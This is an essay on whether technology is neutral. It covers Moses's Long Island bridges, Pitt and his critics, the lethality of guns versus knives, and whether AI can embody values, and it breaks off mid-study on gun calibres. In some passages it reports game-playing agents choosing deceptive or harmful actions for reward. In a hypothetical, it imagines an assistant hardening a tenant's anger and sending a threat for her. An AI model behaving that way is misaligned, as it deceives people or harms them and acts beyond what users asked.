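# Is technology neutral? The claim, and AI systems that escalate their users' intentions

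## What "technology is neutral" claims

People who call technology neutral mean that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly gave the example of a hammer, which can be used to build a house or to torture someone. The mathematician Hannah Fry extended the point to algorithms, writing that GPS began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites both remarks and observes that people assert the idea far more often than they argue for it. The exception he names is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who adapted the title of his defence from a slogan of the American gun debate, "guns don't kill people, people kill people".

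People now make the same comparison about artificial intelligence. In January 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, were arguing over guidelines for code that programmers produce with software tools. One developer objected that calling large language models "just another tool" meant pretending that the project was immune to floods of bad machine-written code. The kernel's chief maintainer, Linus Torvalds (2026), replied in the mailing-list thread *Documentation* that "just a tool" was exactly the statement he wanted. By July he was inviting anyone who disagreed to copy the code and start their own project, or to leave. "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", he wrote in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

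The social network X made a harsher use of the idea, also in January 2026, after people had used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. X's safety account held the users who wrote the prompts responsible, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The network's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, according to Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*. The same Ars Technica article quotes an X user who compared Grok to a pen, which does not decide what it writes. Elavsky (2025) wrote *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* because he was tired of the phrase, and he noted a year later that the essay had become one of the top two results for some web searches on the subject.

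### Three claims in one slogan

Chomsky's hammer example is about what a hammer is, while X's statement about Grok is about who should be held responsible for what Grok produced.

The object thesis is that technological artefacts do not have, contain or embody values. An artefact is something that someone made to perform a function, such as a bridge, a gun or a program, and the values at issue are moral ones such as fairness or autonomy. Heyndels takes the thesis to mean that no artefact could ever embody a moral value, so even a hypothetical counterexample would refute it. He also mentions a weaker version, in which artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. He finds it unclear whether it makes sense to add up values this way. Pitt defends the strong version, arguing that nobody can find values in an object by examining it.

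The user thesis is that a technology has bad effects on balance only if its users have condemnable preferences or act in ignorance. It leaves open what an object can contain. The blame thesis, which X asserted, is that responsibility for harm people do with a technology lies with its users and not its makers.

People easily slide from one of these theses to another, but a person can hold any one of them without the rest. Philosophers often cite the gas chambers of the Holocaust as an artefact with a value built in. Someone who accepts this example has given up the object thesis. But Morrow (2013) points out in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* that she can keep the user thesis, because the killing depended on the vicious preferences of Hitler and his subordinates, without which nobody would have built the chambers. Morrow himself rejects the user thesis, citing cases such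 as overfishing, but he does not conclude that society should hold inventors liable. He argues that inventors cannot foresee most of what an invention leads to, and that the threat of punishment would put reasonable engineers off inventing. He does not think these considerations are decisive, only that the question of liability needs a separate argument.

John Danaher, a philosopher writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests why the blame thesis feels so natural. For most of history, a human being had to conceive, build and use every technology, so there was always a person to praise or blame. That makes it easy to suppose that people carry all of the praise and blame and the technology none. This may be right, but it only places responsibility on some human being, who could be the maker as well as the user. Heyndels warns that developers can use talk of neutrality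 to evade responsibility, and they would do it by treating the user as the only person responsible.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes that technology is not inherently evil in the abstract but is never neutral in practice, because it takes on the character of the people who invent, fund, regulate and use it. In a passage that Pepinster quotes in *Pope Leo warns of dangers of artificial intelligence*, he says developers bear a particular ethical responsibility because every design choice reflects a vision of humanity. He also includes users among the people who shape technology, so they share responsibility with developers.

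Two other senses of "neutral" are separate from this claim. A news feed or a chatbot is politically neutral if it favours no party, and a law is technology-neutral if it applies the same rule whichever device people use. The kernel dispute involved both senses to some extent. Torvalds wanted documentation that sided neither with people who predict disaster nor with people who expect a revolution in software engineering, and the draft guidelines covered tool-generated content in general. Someone could want both kinds of neutrality and still believe that language models do more harm than good.

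### The argument for the user thesis

Morrow states the user thesis with unusual care, and in two halves. Let T be any new piece of technology.

- The invention of T can have bad consequences on balance only if either people's T-relevant preferences are "vicious", or users with "minimally decent" T-relevant preferences act out of ignorance.
- The invention of T can have good consequences on balance only if either people's T-relevant preferences are minimally decent, or users with vicious ones act out of ignorance.

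A preference is T-relevant if it affects whether or how a person uses T. If T is an umbrella, wanting to stay dry is T-relevant on a wet day, but preferring pizza to pastries is not. A preference is vicious if merely having it shows a vice for which others may condemn the person, such as cruelty, greed or recklessness. All other preferences are minimally decent, a bar Morrow deliberately sets low. Wanting one's children to do well is minimally decent, and so are unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for others and the ordinary impatience that leads people to undervalue the future. "On balance" means after counting all of T's effects, good and bad.

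The argument starts from the hard-to-dispute premise that an invention has no effect on the world until somebody uses it or reacts to the prospect that somebody will. Whoever uses it intends to bring something about. The effect is either good or bad on balance, and the user either knew this in advance or did not, so there are four cases.

If the effect is good and the user knew it would be, as when a surgeon uses a knife, she wanted something good, and her preference is at least minimally decent. If the effect is bad and the user knew it would be, he wanted something bad, and his preference is vicious. Italian forces were killing people from aeroplanes in the war of 1911–12, less than a decade after the Wright brothers first flew, and few people hold the pioneers of aviation responsible for that. If the effect is bad and nobody foresaw it, ignorance explains the harm. The inventors and users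 of thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects, may have had perfectly decent aims. In the fourth case, the user does good through ignorance, as when a man shoots a stranger for the thrill of it without realising that the stranger was about to bomb a market. In all four cases, we can attribute the result to what the user wanted or did not know. The argument does not depend on the features of any particular machine, so its conclusion covers every machine.

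This neat argument relies heavily on its ignorance clause. Morrow counts moral ignorance, such as a mistaken idea of what well-being is, as well as factual ignorance. Danaher worries that this makes neutrality too easy to establish, and he would prefer to count only ignorance that the person can be blamed for. His worry seems fair, because almost any disaster involves something that somebody did not know, and a patient who took thalidomide on a doctor's advice could hardly have found out about its dangers.

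A more important gap here is that the four cases leave out where the preference came from. In each of them a person already wants something and then picks up T. Morrow builds the same order into the economic model he uses to explain how inventions change behaviour. His example is Iris, who loves musical theatre and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show means six hours of travel, so she goes to the local theatre. Then a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way. To use invented numbers, if Broadway is worth 10 to her, the local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1, then before the train Broadway comes to 10 − 6 = 4 and she stays in town. Afterwards it comes to 10 − 2 = 8 and she goes. Her behaviour has changed but her preferences have not, and Morrow says outright that the train is not subtly altering her psychology.

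That simplification is sensible for trains. The user thesis makes it easy to extend it to every technology, although its wording does not require this. If a system made a decent user cruel, the resulting harm would involve a vicious preference, and if it misled her instead, she would have acted in ignorance. The thesis would be true in both cases, so showing that a technology changed its users' minds is not enough to refute it as Morrow words it. But such a case would remove the support that the user thesis gives to the blame thesis. "The harm came from what the user wanted" clears the maker only if we also assume that the user wanted it before the product came along, or would have come to want it anyway.

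### Open doors and amplifiers

The best-known attempt at a middle position is the first of the "laws" that the historian Melvin Kranzberg proposed, and described as truisms, in *Technology and History* (1986): "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He explained that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purposes, and that the same technology can have very different results in different settings. His main example was the insecticide DDT. Farmers and health officials used it against pests and the diseases they carry, but it turned out to also threaten the food chain of birds and fish. Rich Western countries banned it, since they could afford substitutes. India kept using it, and according to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, malaria there fell from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500.

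Eric Schatzberg, in Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), remarks that Kranzberg's own discussion hardly makes the law clear. The criticism is understandable, since a defender of the user thesis could accept everything in the DDT story. People didn't foresee the ecological damage, and India and the West differed in their circumstances and in what they needed the chemical for. If "nor is it neutral" means only that inventions have side effects and that settings matter, it contradicts very little of what people mean when they compare technology to a hammer.

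Kranzberg challenges them more a page earlier. The historian Lynn White had written that a technical device only opens a door and compels nobody to go through it. Kranzberg replied that an open door is an invitation. He asked who decides which doors to open, whether the shape of the corridor does not guide a person's steps once she is inside, and whether she can turn back. These questions are about a user's choices after she has started using the tool, and the four cases in the argument for the user thesis stop before that point. Kranzberg said that historians did not know the answers.

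Another middle position treats technology as an amplifier. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who spent years on computing projects for poor communities in India, argued in his book *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies the intent and capacity that people already have. On this view, computers can help a well-run school but will not rescue a bad one. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expressed a similar idea when he called AI "bicycles for the mind". The phrase appears in Storyboard18's *AI's 2026 identity crisis* (2026) alongside the observation that skilled writers, artists and programmers get better results from AI tools than unskilled ones do. Skilled people presumably get better results without the tools too, so that observation alone shows only that the tools have not reversed the ranking. The amplifier view concedes more than the hammer comparison does, since an amplifier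 makes a large difference to what happens, but it still assumes that people have already formed their intent before technology amplifies it.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, dispute that order. They argue that technologies shape the "choice architecture" within which people later make decisions. A new transport system or medical treatment makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, creates new possibilities, and sometimes closes off others for good. It affects both which outcomes people can reach and which they are likely to pursue. They conclude that no technology of any scale is value neutral, in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged.

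That conclusion is true, but it establishes less than it seems to. Hardly anyone who calls a hammer neutral thinks the world would have as many houses without hammers. By Gabriel and Ghazavi's standard, Iris's train is not neutral either, and a defender of the user thesis can reply that Iris still chose. Their remark about what people are likely to pursue is a more serious challenge because it concerns the aims themselves, but they assert it in passing and do not test it. They also give a reason to expect AI to be different. Hammers and pencils cannot respond to their surroundings, whereas an AI system can learn new ways of responding and arrive at solutions, or failures, that surprise its designers. The comparison of Grok to a pen leaves this out, since a prompt only partly determines what an image generator produces, while the hand holding a pen determines what it writes.

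### Escalation

This report uses its own definition of escalation. A system escalates a user's intention when it changes the intention rather than merely serving it, making it stronger, more certain or further-reaching than the one the user would have had, or seen carried out, without the system.

Escalation can take three forms. Suppose a tenant who is annoyed about a broken boiler asks an AI system for help with a complaint. In the first form, her belief and resolve grow stronger, so that after an hour of replies she is sure her landlord is acting out of malice, when at the start she only suspected neglect. In the second, her belief stays the same but the means get worse, because the system drafts and sends a threat where she would have sent a letter. In the third, the scope widens, and the complaint goes to the landlord's employer and all his other tenants. The last two forms can occur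 without any change in what the tenant thinks, so the definition covers what is carried out for her as well as what she wants.

Whether a system has escalated a user's intentions depends on the baseline, which is what the same user would have thought or done without the system, or with a differently designed one. If the tenant would have become just as furious alone, nothing has escalated. Showing that a system's users are angrier than other people is not enough, since angry people may be the ones who seek it out. The two versions of the baseline can also give different answers. Without any system, the tenant might have sent the threat herself, but with one that asked for her approval before sending anything, she might have slept on it. A maker who points out that users would have behaved just as badly without the product has not addressed whether they would have behaved better with a different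 design.

A system that acts on a user repeatedly can change her intentions much more than one that acts on her once. If an intention starts with a strength of 1 and each round of exchange multiplies it by a gain *g*, its strength after *n* rounds is *g* to the power *n*. Ten rounds with a gain of 1.1 multiply the intention by about 2.6, while ten rounds with a gain of 0.9 shrink it to about 0.35. A user might well fail to notice a change of ten per cent in any single round. The change compounds through a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. The reply alters what the user thinks, and what she thinks goes into her next message. A hammer creates no such loop, because the carpenter's tenth blow starts from the same plan as the first.

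Nobody can measure the strength of an intention directly, and the constant gain is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. If the first round instead adds ten per cent and each later round adds half the percentage of the one before, ten rounds raise the intention by only about 21 per cent, and further rounds add almost nothing. Friends, sleep and second thoughts can also push the gain below 1, which weakens the intention. So a loop does not have to escalate without limit, and we need measurements to tell whether one does.

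The arithmetic is the same whatever the intention is for. Suppose one user wants to help a neighbour, with a strength of 3, and another wants to hurt one, with a strength of 2. After ten rounds at a gain of 1.1, the strengths are about 7.8 and 5.2, still in a ratio of three to two. The amplifier has favoured neither aim, so a defender of neutrality can fairly call it neutral between them. But this neutrality is limited. If people act on an intention only when its strength reaches 5, neither user would have acted before and both will now, and the help to one neighbour does not undo the harm to the other. The example also assumes that both intentions are amplified equally. A system whose replies strengthened anger more than patience would not be neutral even in this limited sense.

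Escalation can also be good. After ten rounds with a well-designed program, a smoker who half wants to quit may have set a date and told his family. Danaher makes a similar point about costs. He notes that Morrow's examples all show technology biasing people toward the bad, but that cheap monitoring can make it easier to enforce an agreement to cooperate, and cheaper medicines can reach more people. He adds that if users do not carry all of the blame for the bad effects, they cannot claim all of the credit for the good ones. A program with a gain below 1 also alters its user's intention, as when its replies calm her rage until she drops a cruel plan.

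## Low bridges on Long Island: can an object carry values?

The best-known counterexample to the object thesis is a set of road bridges on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, laid out landscaped roads, called parkways, that took drivers to the parks and beaches. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) pointed out that the two hundred or so overpasses above these roads are unusually low. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. In Winner's account, Moses deliberately chose a height that kept buses off the parkways. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, but poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses could not use the roads to get there. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway to the beach.

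Winner argued that Moses had settled who could easily get to the beach before anybody drove there. People who think of technology as a neutral tool ask whether its users use it well or badly, but the drivers on the parkways were using the roads innocently, and the harm did not depend on them. A defender of the user thesis can answer as Morrow does about the gas chambers, because on this account the harm goes back to Moses's vicious preference. That answer does not defend the object thesis, because Winner wrote that the concrete and steel themselves embody social inequality.

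### What Moses intended

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces it to two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described noticing the bridges from his car, buying a yardstick and measuring a clearance of eleven feet at the curb. Koppelman knew the height firsthand but inferred the motive. Only Shapiro claimed to have received an order, and he was speaking decades later.

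Joerges had a simpler explanation for the missing buses. American park authorities generally banned buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles from parkways, a rule that went back to the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Engineers who corresponded with Joerges saw no reason to pay for taller bridges when tall vehicles had other routes. Ordinary roads ran beside the parkways, and a railway had run from Manhattan since 1877.

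Joerges did not think this exonerated Moses. He called Moses a "structural racist", as he thought nearly everyone in the East Coast establishment was at the time. But he also quoted a 1951 report in which Moses observed that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away from his beaches. Moses's regret counts against the claim that he built the bridges to keep them away, though he may have been worried about overcrowding at Coney Island, where they went instead.

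Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same journal and printed a bus timetable at the end of their article. They had discussed with the editor whether to publish the timetable alone, as the shortest definitive refutation ever published. A timetable can show that buses run but not what Moses was thinking in the 1920s, which Woolgar and Cooper did not claim to know. They treated the story as an urban legend that would persist however often it was debunked. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that he had never offered his own version as definitive either, and that he had deliberately chosen revisionist historians of Moses as his sources.

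The planning historian Thomas Campanella later compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's had substantially lower clearances, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, took this to show that Caro was probably right. The comparison counts against Joerges's suggestion that Moses broke no norm of bridge-building, but it doesn't establish why he built them so low. If the law already kept buses off the road, low bridges would have made little difference, unless Moses expected a later government to change the law. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, accepts that the overpasses were lower but says that historians largely discount the claim about Moses's motive.

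The bridges do enforce the ban, whatever Moses intended. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes them as a physical constraint backing up a legal one, and cites an April 2018 crash in which a coach full of students hit a Long Island overpass.

### Why an imaginary bridge would do

The philosophers who use this example mostly don't mind whether it is true, because a hypothetical counterexample would be enough to refute the strong version of the object thesis that Pitt defends. An official on another island could write in his diary that he wants low bridges to keep Black passengers off the beach, have no other reason for the height, and live to see the plan succeed. If those bridges would embody racism, then artefacts can embody values, even if the real Moses was thinking about landscape or cost.

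Pitt could accept every detail of the imaginary case, including the diary, and still reply that the racism is in the official. The case avoids the historians' objections, but someone still has to explain how a value could get from the official into the bridge.

Two of Winner's other examples complicate this question. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he scrapped them after three years. But unskilled men could run them, and by then he had used them to break the skilled moulders' union, which was why he had bought them. McCormick's motive is clearer than Moses's. But a factory with no union could have installed the same machines during a shortage of skilled labour. The purpose seems to lie in McCormick's decision to buy the machines, and it is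 hard to find in the machines themselves.

The mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s, presents the opposite difficulty. It saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine's size and price favoured some people over others, but Winner knew of nobody who thought its developers had plotted this. If the harvester embodies a value, that value cannot have come from a designer's malicious intention.

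### Pitt and the blueprint

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either embody no values at all or embody them only trivially.

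To support the claim that nobody can identify the values, Pitt imagines laying out the drawings for one of Moses's overpasses and asking his opponent to point to the value. If she points to the arrow marked with the bridge's height, he replies that the drawing is full of numbers, including the depth of the roadbed. He asks what principle makes one of them a human value and the other a plain measurement. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help, because one sees only stone and pavement. He asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

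He adds that people see different values in the same thing. The president of Virginia Tech may see prestige in its football stadium, the players a route to a professional career, and the students everything good about the university. If the stadium contains values, he asks, whose are they?

With the word "trivially", Pitt concedes that people's values affect what they make. Engineers considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling must decide how sure they need to be that it is safe, and the answer depends on how much they care about safety and money. The finished ceiling reflects that choice. But every human decision involves such weighing, so for Pitt, to call the ceiling value-laden is only to say that people made it.

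Pitt's argument depends a good deal on his definition of a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Concrete can't endorse anything, so, as Miller complains, the definition nearly guarantees the conclusion that objects can't carry values. Heyndels has a neater objection, that a value is what people endorse and not their endorsement of it. An object might therefore serve or damage fairness, for example, without approving of anything.

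### Dikes, benches and furnaces

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller quotes at length, offer the sea dike as an artefact with an obvious value. They first require that an embodied value depend on the object's own physical properties. A stamp's rarity does not qualify, because it is not a property of the paper. A knife does not work as an example either, because cutting is distinct from the good or evil that someone does by cutting. They think a dike is different because its function is to protect people from flooding, and safety from flooding is the value for which engineers build it.

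This argument stops being persuasive once the dike is described as a bank of earth that blocks water, because an army could use the same bank to keep a captured town flooded. Van de Poel and Kroes can reply that this would be a misuse, since engineers built the dike for safety. But that reply depends largely on the designers' purpose, and Pitt never denied that designers have purposes.

Miller tries to tie an artefact's purpose to its material. He proposes that an artefact can be said to embody a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. This answers the question about the blueprint. The depth of the roadbed has an ordinary engineering justification, because cars need a surface that holds. In Winner's account, the height of the overpass has no justification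 except keeping buses out. This is a principled difference between the two measurements, and we can establish it by asking engineers and historians.

His cases also include city benches whose high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down. The death-camp furnaces fit the principle best, because it is hard to think of a decent reason for their design. Miller, drawing on the philosopher Eric Katz, explains that unlike ordinary crematorium furnaces, they had extra chambers to speed up the burning and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, since no families would be burying them.

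Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story is true. But if Joerges is right about the cost, the legal ban and the care Moses took to fit each bridge to its surroundings, the low height had other reasonable justifications and Miller's principle does not apply to the bridges. The bench is also a doubtful case, because its bar helps people with bad knees stand up. A designer could exempt almost any hostile feature from the principle by finding a minor, respectable use for it. Miller offers only a sufficient condition, so an object that fails to meet it might still embody a value, but we could not use the principle to identify such objects.

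Miller has a better answer to the charge of triviality: unlike a decision, a bridge doesn't change when opinion does. He writes that the overpasses went on restricting Black travellers even after America had moved a long way from the racism of Moses's day. His other example, the New York subway, doesn't depend on disputed motives. Designers could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water mains and power lines. Choices built in concrete are more expensive to reverse than most decisions.

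### Functions, including ones nobody intended

Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks several of Miller's arguments fail. Miller says people can sometimes identify values directly from an artefact, such as a danger sign, whose shape and reflective surface serve safety along with its message. Heyndels replies that a defender of neutrality can accept all of this. The sign needs paint and metal to carry its message, but the same metal could carry any message, and human readers supply the meaning. Miller also argues that embodied values work partly because people don't notice them, so values can be present without being identifiable. Heyndels answers that something may be hard to identify but not impossible. Most people could not tell from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer could.

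He himself rejects the assumption that a bridge is only a physical object. Physics can be used to describe its mass, shape and position, but "bad bridge" and "broken hammer" are not concepts in physics. A defective hammer is one that fails to do what it is for. So a full description of an artefact must include its function, which people can discover by ordinary research. Biologists worked out what hearts do, and historians try to find out what a builder meant a bridge to do. The dispute over Caro's interviews is an example of such historical research, although it is inconclusive.

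Heyndels sorts functions in two ways. First, some functions explain why a thing exists or survives, as turning lights on and off explains why there are light switches, while others are simply contributions to a larger system, as a battery contributes to a car. Second, either kind may be intended or unintended. A totem pole may last for centuries because it holds a group together, even though no member ever intended that. In 2009 two people showed in an online video that an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera can contribute to a system of unequal treatment even if nobody wanted it to, and Heyndels concludes that such a device goes against the value of fairness. His account can treat the tomato harvester the same way.

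Heyndels's account also allows an artefact's value to change. The philosopher Michael Klenk had objected that van de Poel and Kroes tie this value to the designer's intentions, so it could never change. Heyndels also counts the intentions of later users. If an army kept the dike as a weapon for a century, he could say that its value had changed.

Heyndels's argument is weakest where it moves from functions to values. An engineer can measure how often a camera misses dark-skinned faces, but calling this unfair is a further judgement, and Pitt could say that the engineer found the function and supplied the value herself. The idea of contributing to a system is also very broad. Heyndels admits that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to her family, her sports club and the world economy. If each contribution counted, every object would carry many values, most of them faint. He limits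 this problem by considering only artefacts that sustain serious harms such as social inequality, but that choice is also a judgement we make.

Still, Pitt's demand looks too strict when taken this far. We can't weigh the value of a forged banknote, but we don't conclude that the note is physically and legally the same as a real one. If "embody" means that the value is a visible ingredient, Pitt is right, and no important participant in the debate disagrees with him. If it means that an object's design in itself favours or harms a value for people who live around it, the furnaces and the subway stairs are enough to refute the object thesis, whatever historians conclude about Moses.

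### A defence without blueprints, and Floridi's double charge

Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, defends neutrality by picturing the world as a set of possible situations with links between them. People act to move to situations they value more, and a technology adds or removes a link. If the only way from A to B runs through C, a tunnel adds a direct link from A to B, and many people will start to take it. Iba argues that the link has no value in itself and only shows the values of the people who use it. He also thinks that attributing values to machines treats them as human and excuses real humans from responsibility.

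The model is clear and can represent everything Winner said about the bridges. In its terms, Moses removed the parkway link between a city bus stop and Jones Beach. Iba would add that its absence harmed people's values and that Moses was to blame. He and Winner then disagree about very little except the word "embody". Iba's title grants that technologies are not always beneficial.

Miller thinks it still matters in practice whether we call an object neutral. If gas chambers are neutral, he argues, engineers asked to build them must weigh their good possible uses against the bad ones, but if the chambers are evil in themselves, the engineers must simply refuse. This is not very convincing, because an engineer who expects a building to be used only for murder has enough reason to refuse without deciding whether the building itself is evil. Miller is more convincing when he says that a belief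 in neutrality discourages engineers from asking whether they should build something. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks, and that the apparent neutrality of technology had left them without scruples.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2023 that no technology is neutral because every technology carries a double charge, one toward good and one toward evil, and that design affects the balance between them. This differs from the weak neutrality that Heyndels mentions, in which the opposing values cancel out. A dike that makes a town safe may also dry out the marsh behind it, and treating these effects as canceling out would hide what each group gained or lost. Floridi's view usefully encourages people to look for both charges. But if every technology has both, finding them in a new device adds no information,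 and the interesting questions are how strong each charge is and who can change it.

### Can an AI model embody a moral value?

Pitt's bridge cannot choose anything, which is why Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, think AI is a better test of his view. Even on Pitt's definition, a value involves preferring some states of the world and acting to bring them about. An artificial agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing among actions, does something at least similar.

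Swoboda and Lauwaert hold that a design embodies a value if the design alone gives good reason to expect results in line with that value. They don't claim that anyone will see the value inside the program. But good results are not quite enough. A cash machine reports account balances correctly, but nobody gave it any representation of honesty. They therefore look for systems with an internal model of morality that ranks the available options.

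Their evidence comes from experiments that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Pan's team used 134 text adventure games in which the player repeatedly chooses an action, and annotated the choices for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing and deception. One agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, which meant trial and error with points for in-game achievements. In a second version, the researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgements of everyday situations. It gave every possible action an immorality score, and a bad score lowered the reward that the agent expected from that action. For example, smuggling a book out of a shop would score worse than putting it back on the shelf, so the agent would become less likely to smuggle it out.

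The agent with the conscience did better in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, with and without an instruction to behave morally. With the instruction, it did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It behaved best when they also told it to ignore the achievements.

The conscience is fair evidence, by Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard, that an object can carry values. It is part of the system, it ranks actions by how wrong people find them, and removing it changes behaviour in a mostly predictable direction. Pitt could say that the values belong to the people who judged the training examples, and the values did originate with them. But they now rank the system's options and steer its choices without any person present, so he would have to explain what more is needed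 for a value to be "in" a system.

The written instruction is weaker evidence. The same model behaved differently with and without a paragraph about altruism, and a user could presumably write the opposite paragraph. In that respect, the model resembles a tool that follows its user's wishes more than an object with its own values. It is also odd to call the original game-player "value-free", as they do. Its designers rewarded achievements, some of which require cruelty, so one could predict from the design that it would often do wrong. The standard that makes the conscience value-laden therefore makes the agent without one value-laden too, although its design favoured bad behaviour.

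Swoboda and Lauwaert go too far when they say that aligning AI with human values would be conceptually impossible if technology were necessarily neutral. A neutralist can want an agent that doesn't steal, and can train one, while insisting that she values honesty and the agent doesn't. Iba was less firm, writing in 2014 that sufficiently advanced AI systems might plausibly make value judgements and that, if they did, he would have to revisit his argument.

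### What the debate leaves out

Whether an object carries values is a separate question from whether it changes what its users want. A bus passenger turned back by a low bridge still wants to go to the beach, and bars on a bench change where a homeless man sleeps but not his wish to lie down. The artificial conscience changes what the agent picks, but the games had no human user whose aims it could alter. Pitt could be right about blueprints even if some device made its users crueller, and an object could be value-laden under Miller's principle without affecting what anybody wanted.

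The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies shape the people who hold them as well as what those people can do. Miller is sympathetic but notes that people's accounts conflict. During his own military service, a rifle felt to him like a heavy broomstick, while another man wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager had made him feel like a superhero. Judging whether a gun changed what its holder wanted requires knowing what the holder would have wanted without it, which can't be learned by inspecting the gun.

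## Guns and fishing fleets: how tools change outcomes without changing intentions

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is plainly true if it means that a gun has no wishes. But in arguments about gun control, the slogan usually comes with a prediction that someone determined to kill will find a way, so taking away the gun would save few lives. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang made this prediction in 1958, after studying homicides in Philadelphia. He thought that most people who had shot someone dead would have killed with another weapon if they hadn't had a gun.

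### Guns, knives and calibres

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, Zimring (1968) tested Wolfgang's prediction on Chicago police records. From 1965 to 1967, the police recorded 16,127 non-fatal and 391 fatal knife attacks, compared with 5,583 non-fatal and 777 fatal gun attacks. About 2.4 per cent of knife attacks and 12.2 per cent of gun attacks were therefore fatal, which made gun attacks roughly five times as likely to kill.

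Zimring inferred from the circumstances of Chicago's homicides in 1967 that many killers had never settled on killing. This was his answer to the objection that people who mean to kill choose guns. He found that 82 per cent of the homicides grew out of quarrels over such things as money, drink or domestic life, and in 54 per cent the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30 per cent of the people who died of gunshots had more than one wound, although most guns hold several rounds. When a bar fight ends with one man down, whether he survives depends a good deal on the weapon.

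Zimring also compared the locations of wounds in 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks from four weeks in late 1967. Seventy per cent of the knife attacks caused a wound to the head, neck, shoulders or trunk, but only 56 per cent of the gun attacks did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a bullet in the leg may have been meant for the chest, though Zimring replied that a gunman who misses can fire again. He then made the assumptions least favourable to his view, counting every gun attack as serious but a knife attack only if it left a puncture wound in a dangerous place, and found that gun attacks were still fatal two and a half times as often.

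Zimring did not use the five-to-one ratio to forecast how many lives removing guns would save. If every gun attack became an average knife attack, four-fifths of the gun deaths would disappear, but some of the gunmen were single-minded killers who would have done more damage with a knife than the average knife attacker. He therefore said only that the effect of removing guns looked "quite substantial". Experts still disagree widely about its size. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot*, cite a RAND Corporation survey about what would happen if a policy prevented some gun homicides. Experts who favoured permissive gun laws typically thought that 90 per cent of those killings would happen anyway by other means, while those who favoured restrictive laws typically thought 20 per cent would. On Zimring's figures, the 90 per cent estimate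 would require the former gunmen to kill with knives more than four times as often as Chicago's knife attackers did, which seems unlikely because most of them had attacked during quarrels.

People who choose guns may differ from people who choose knives, so Braga and Cook compared guns with other guns, as Zimring had done in a later study. They started from the 221 gun homicides that the Boston police recorded from 2010 to 2014 and a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 people who survived a shooting. After exclusions they had 511 victims, and for 367 of them the police knew the gun's calibre, which is roughly the width of the bullet.

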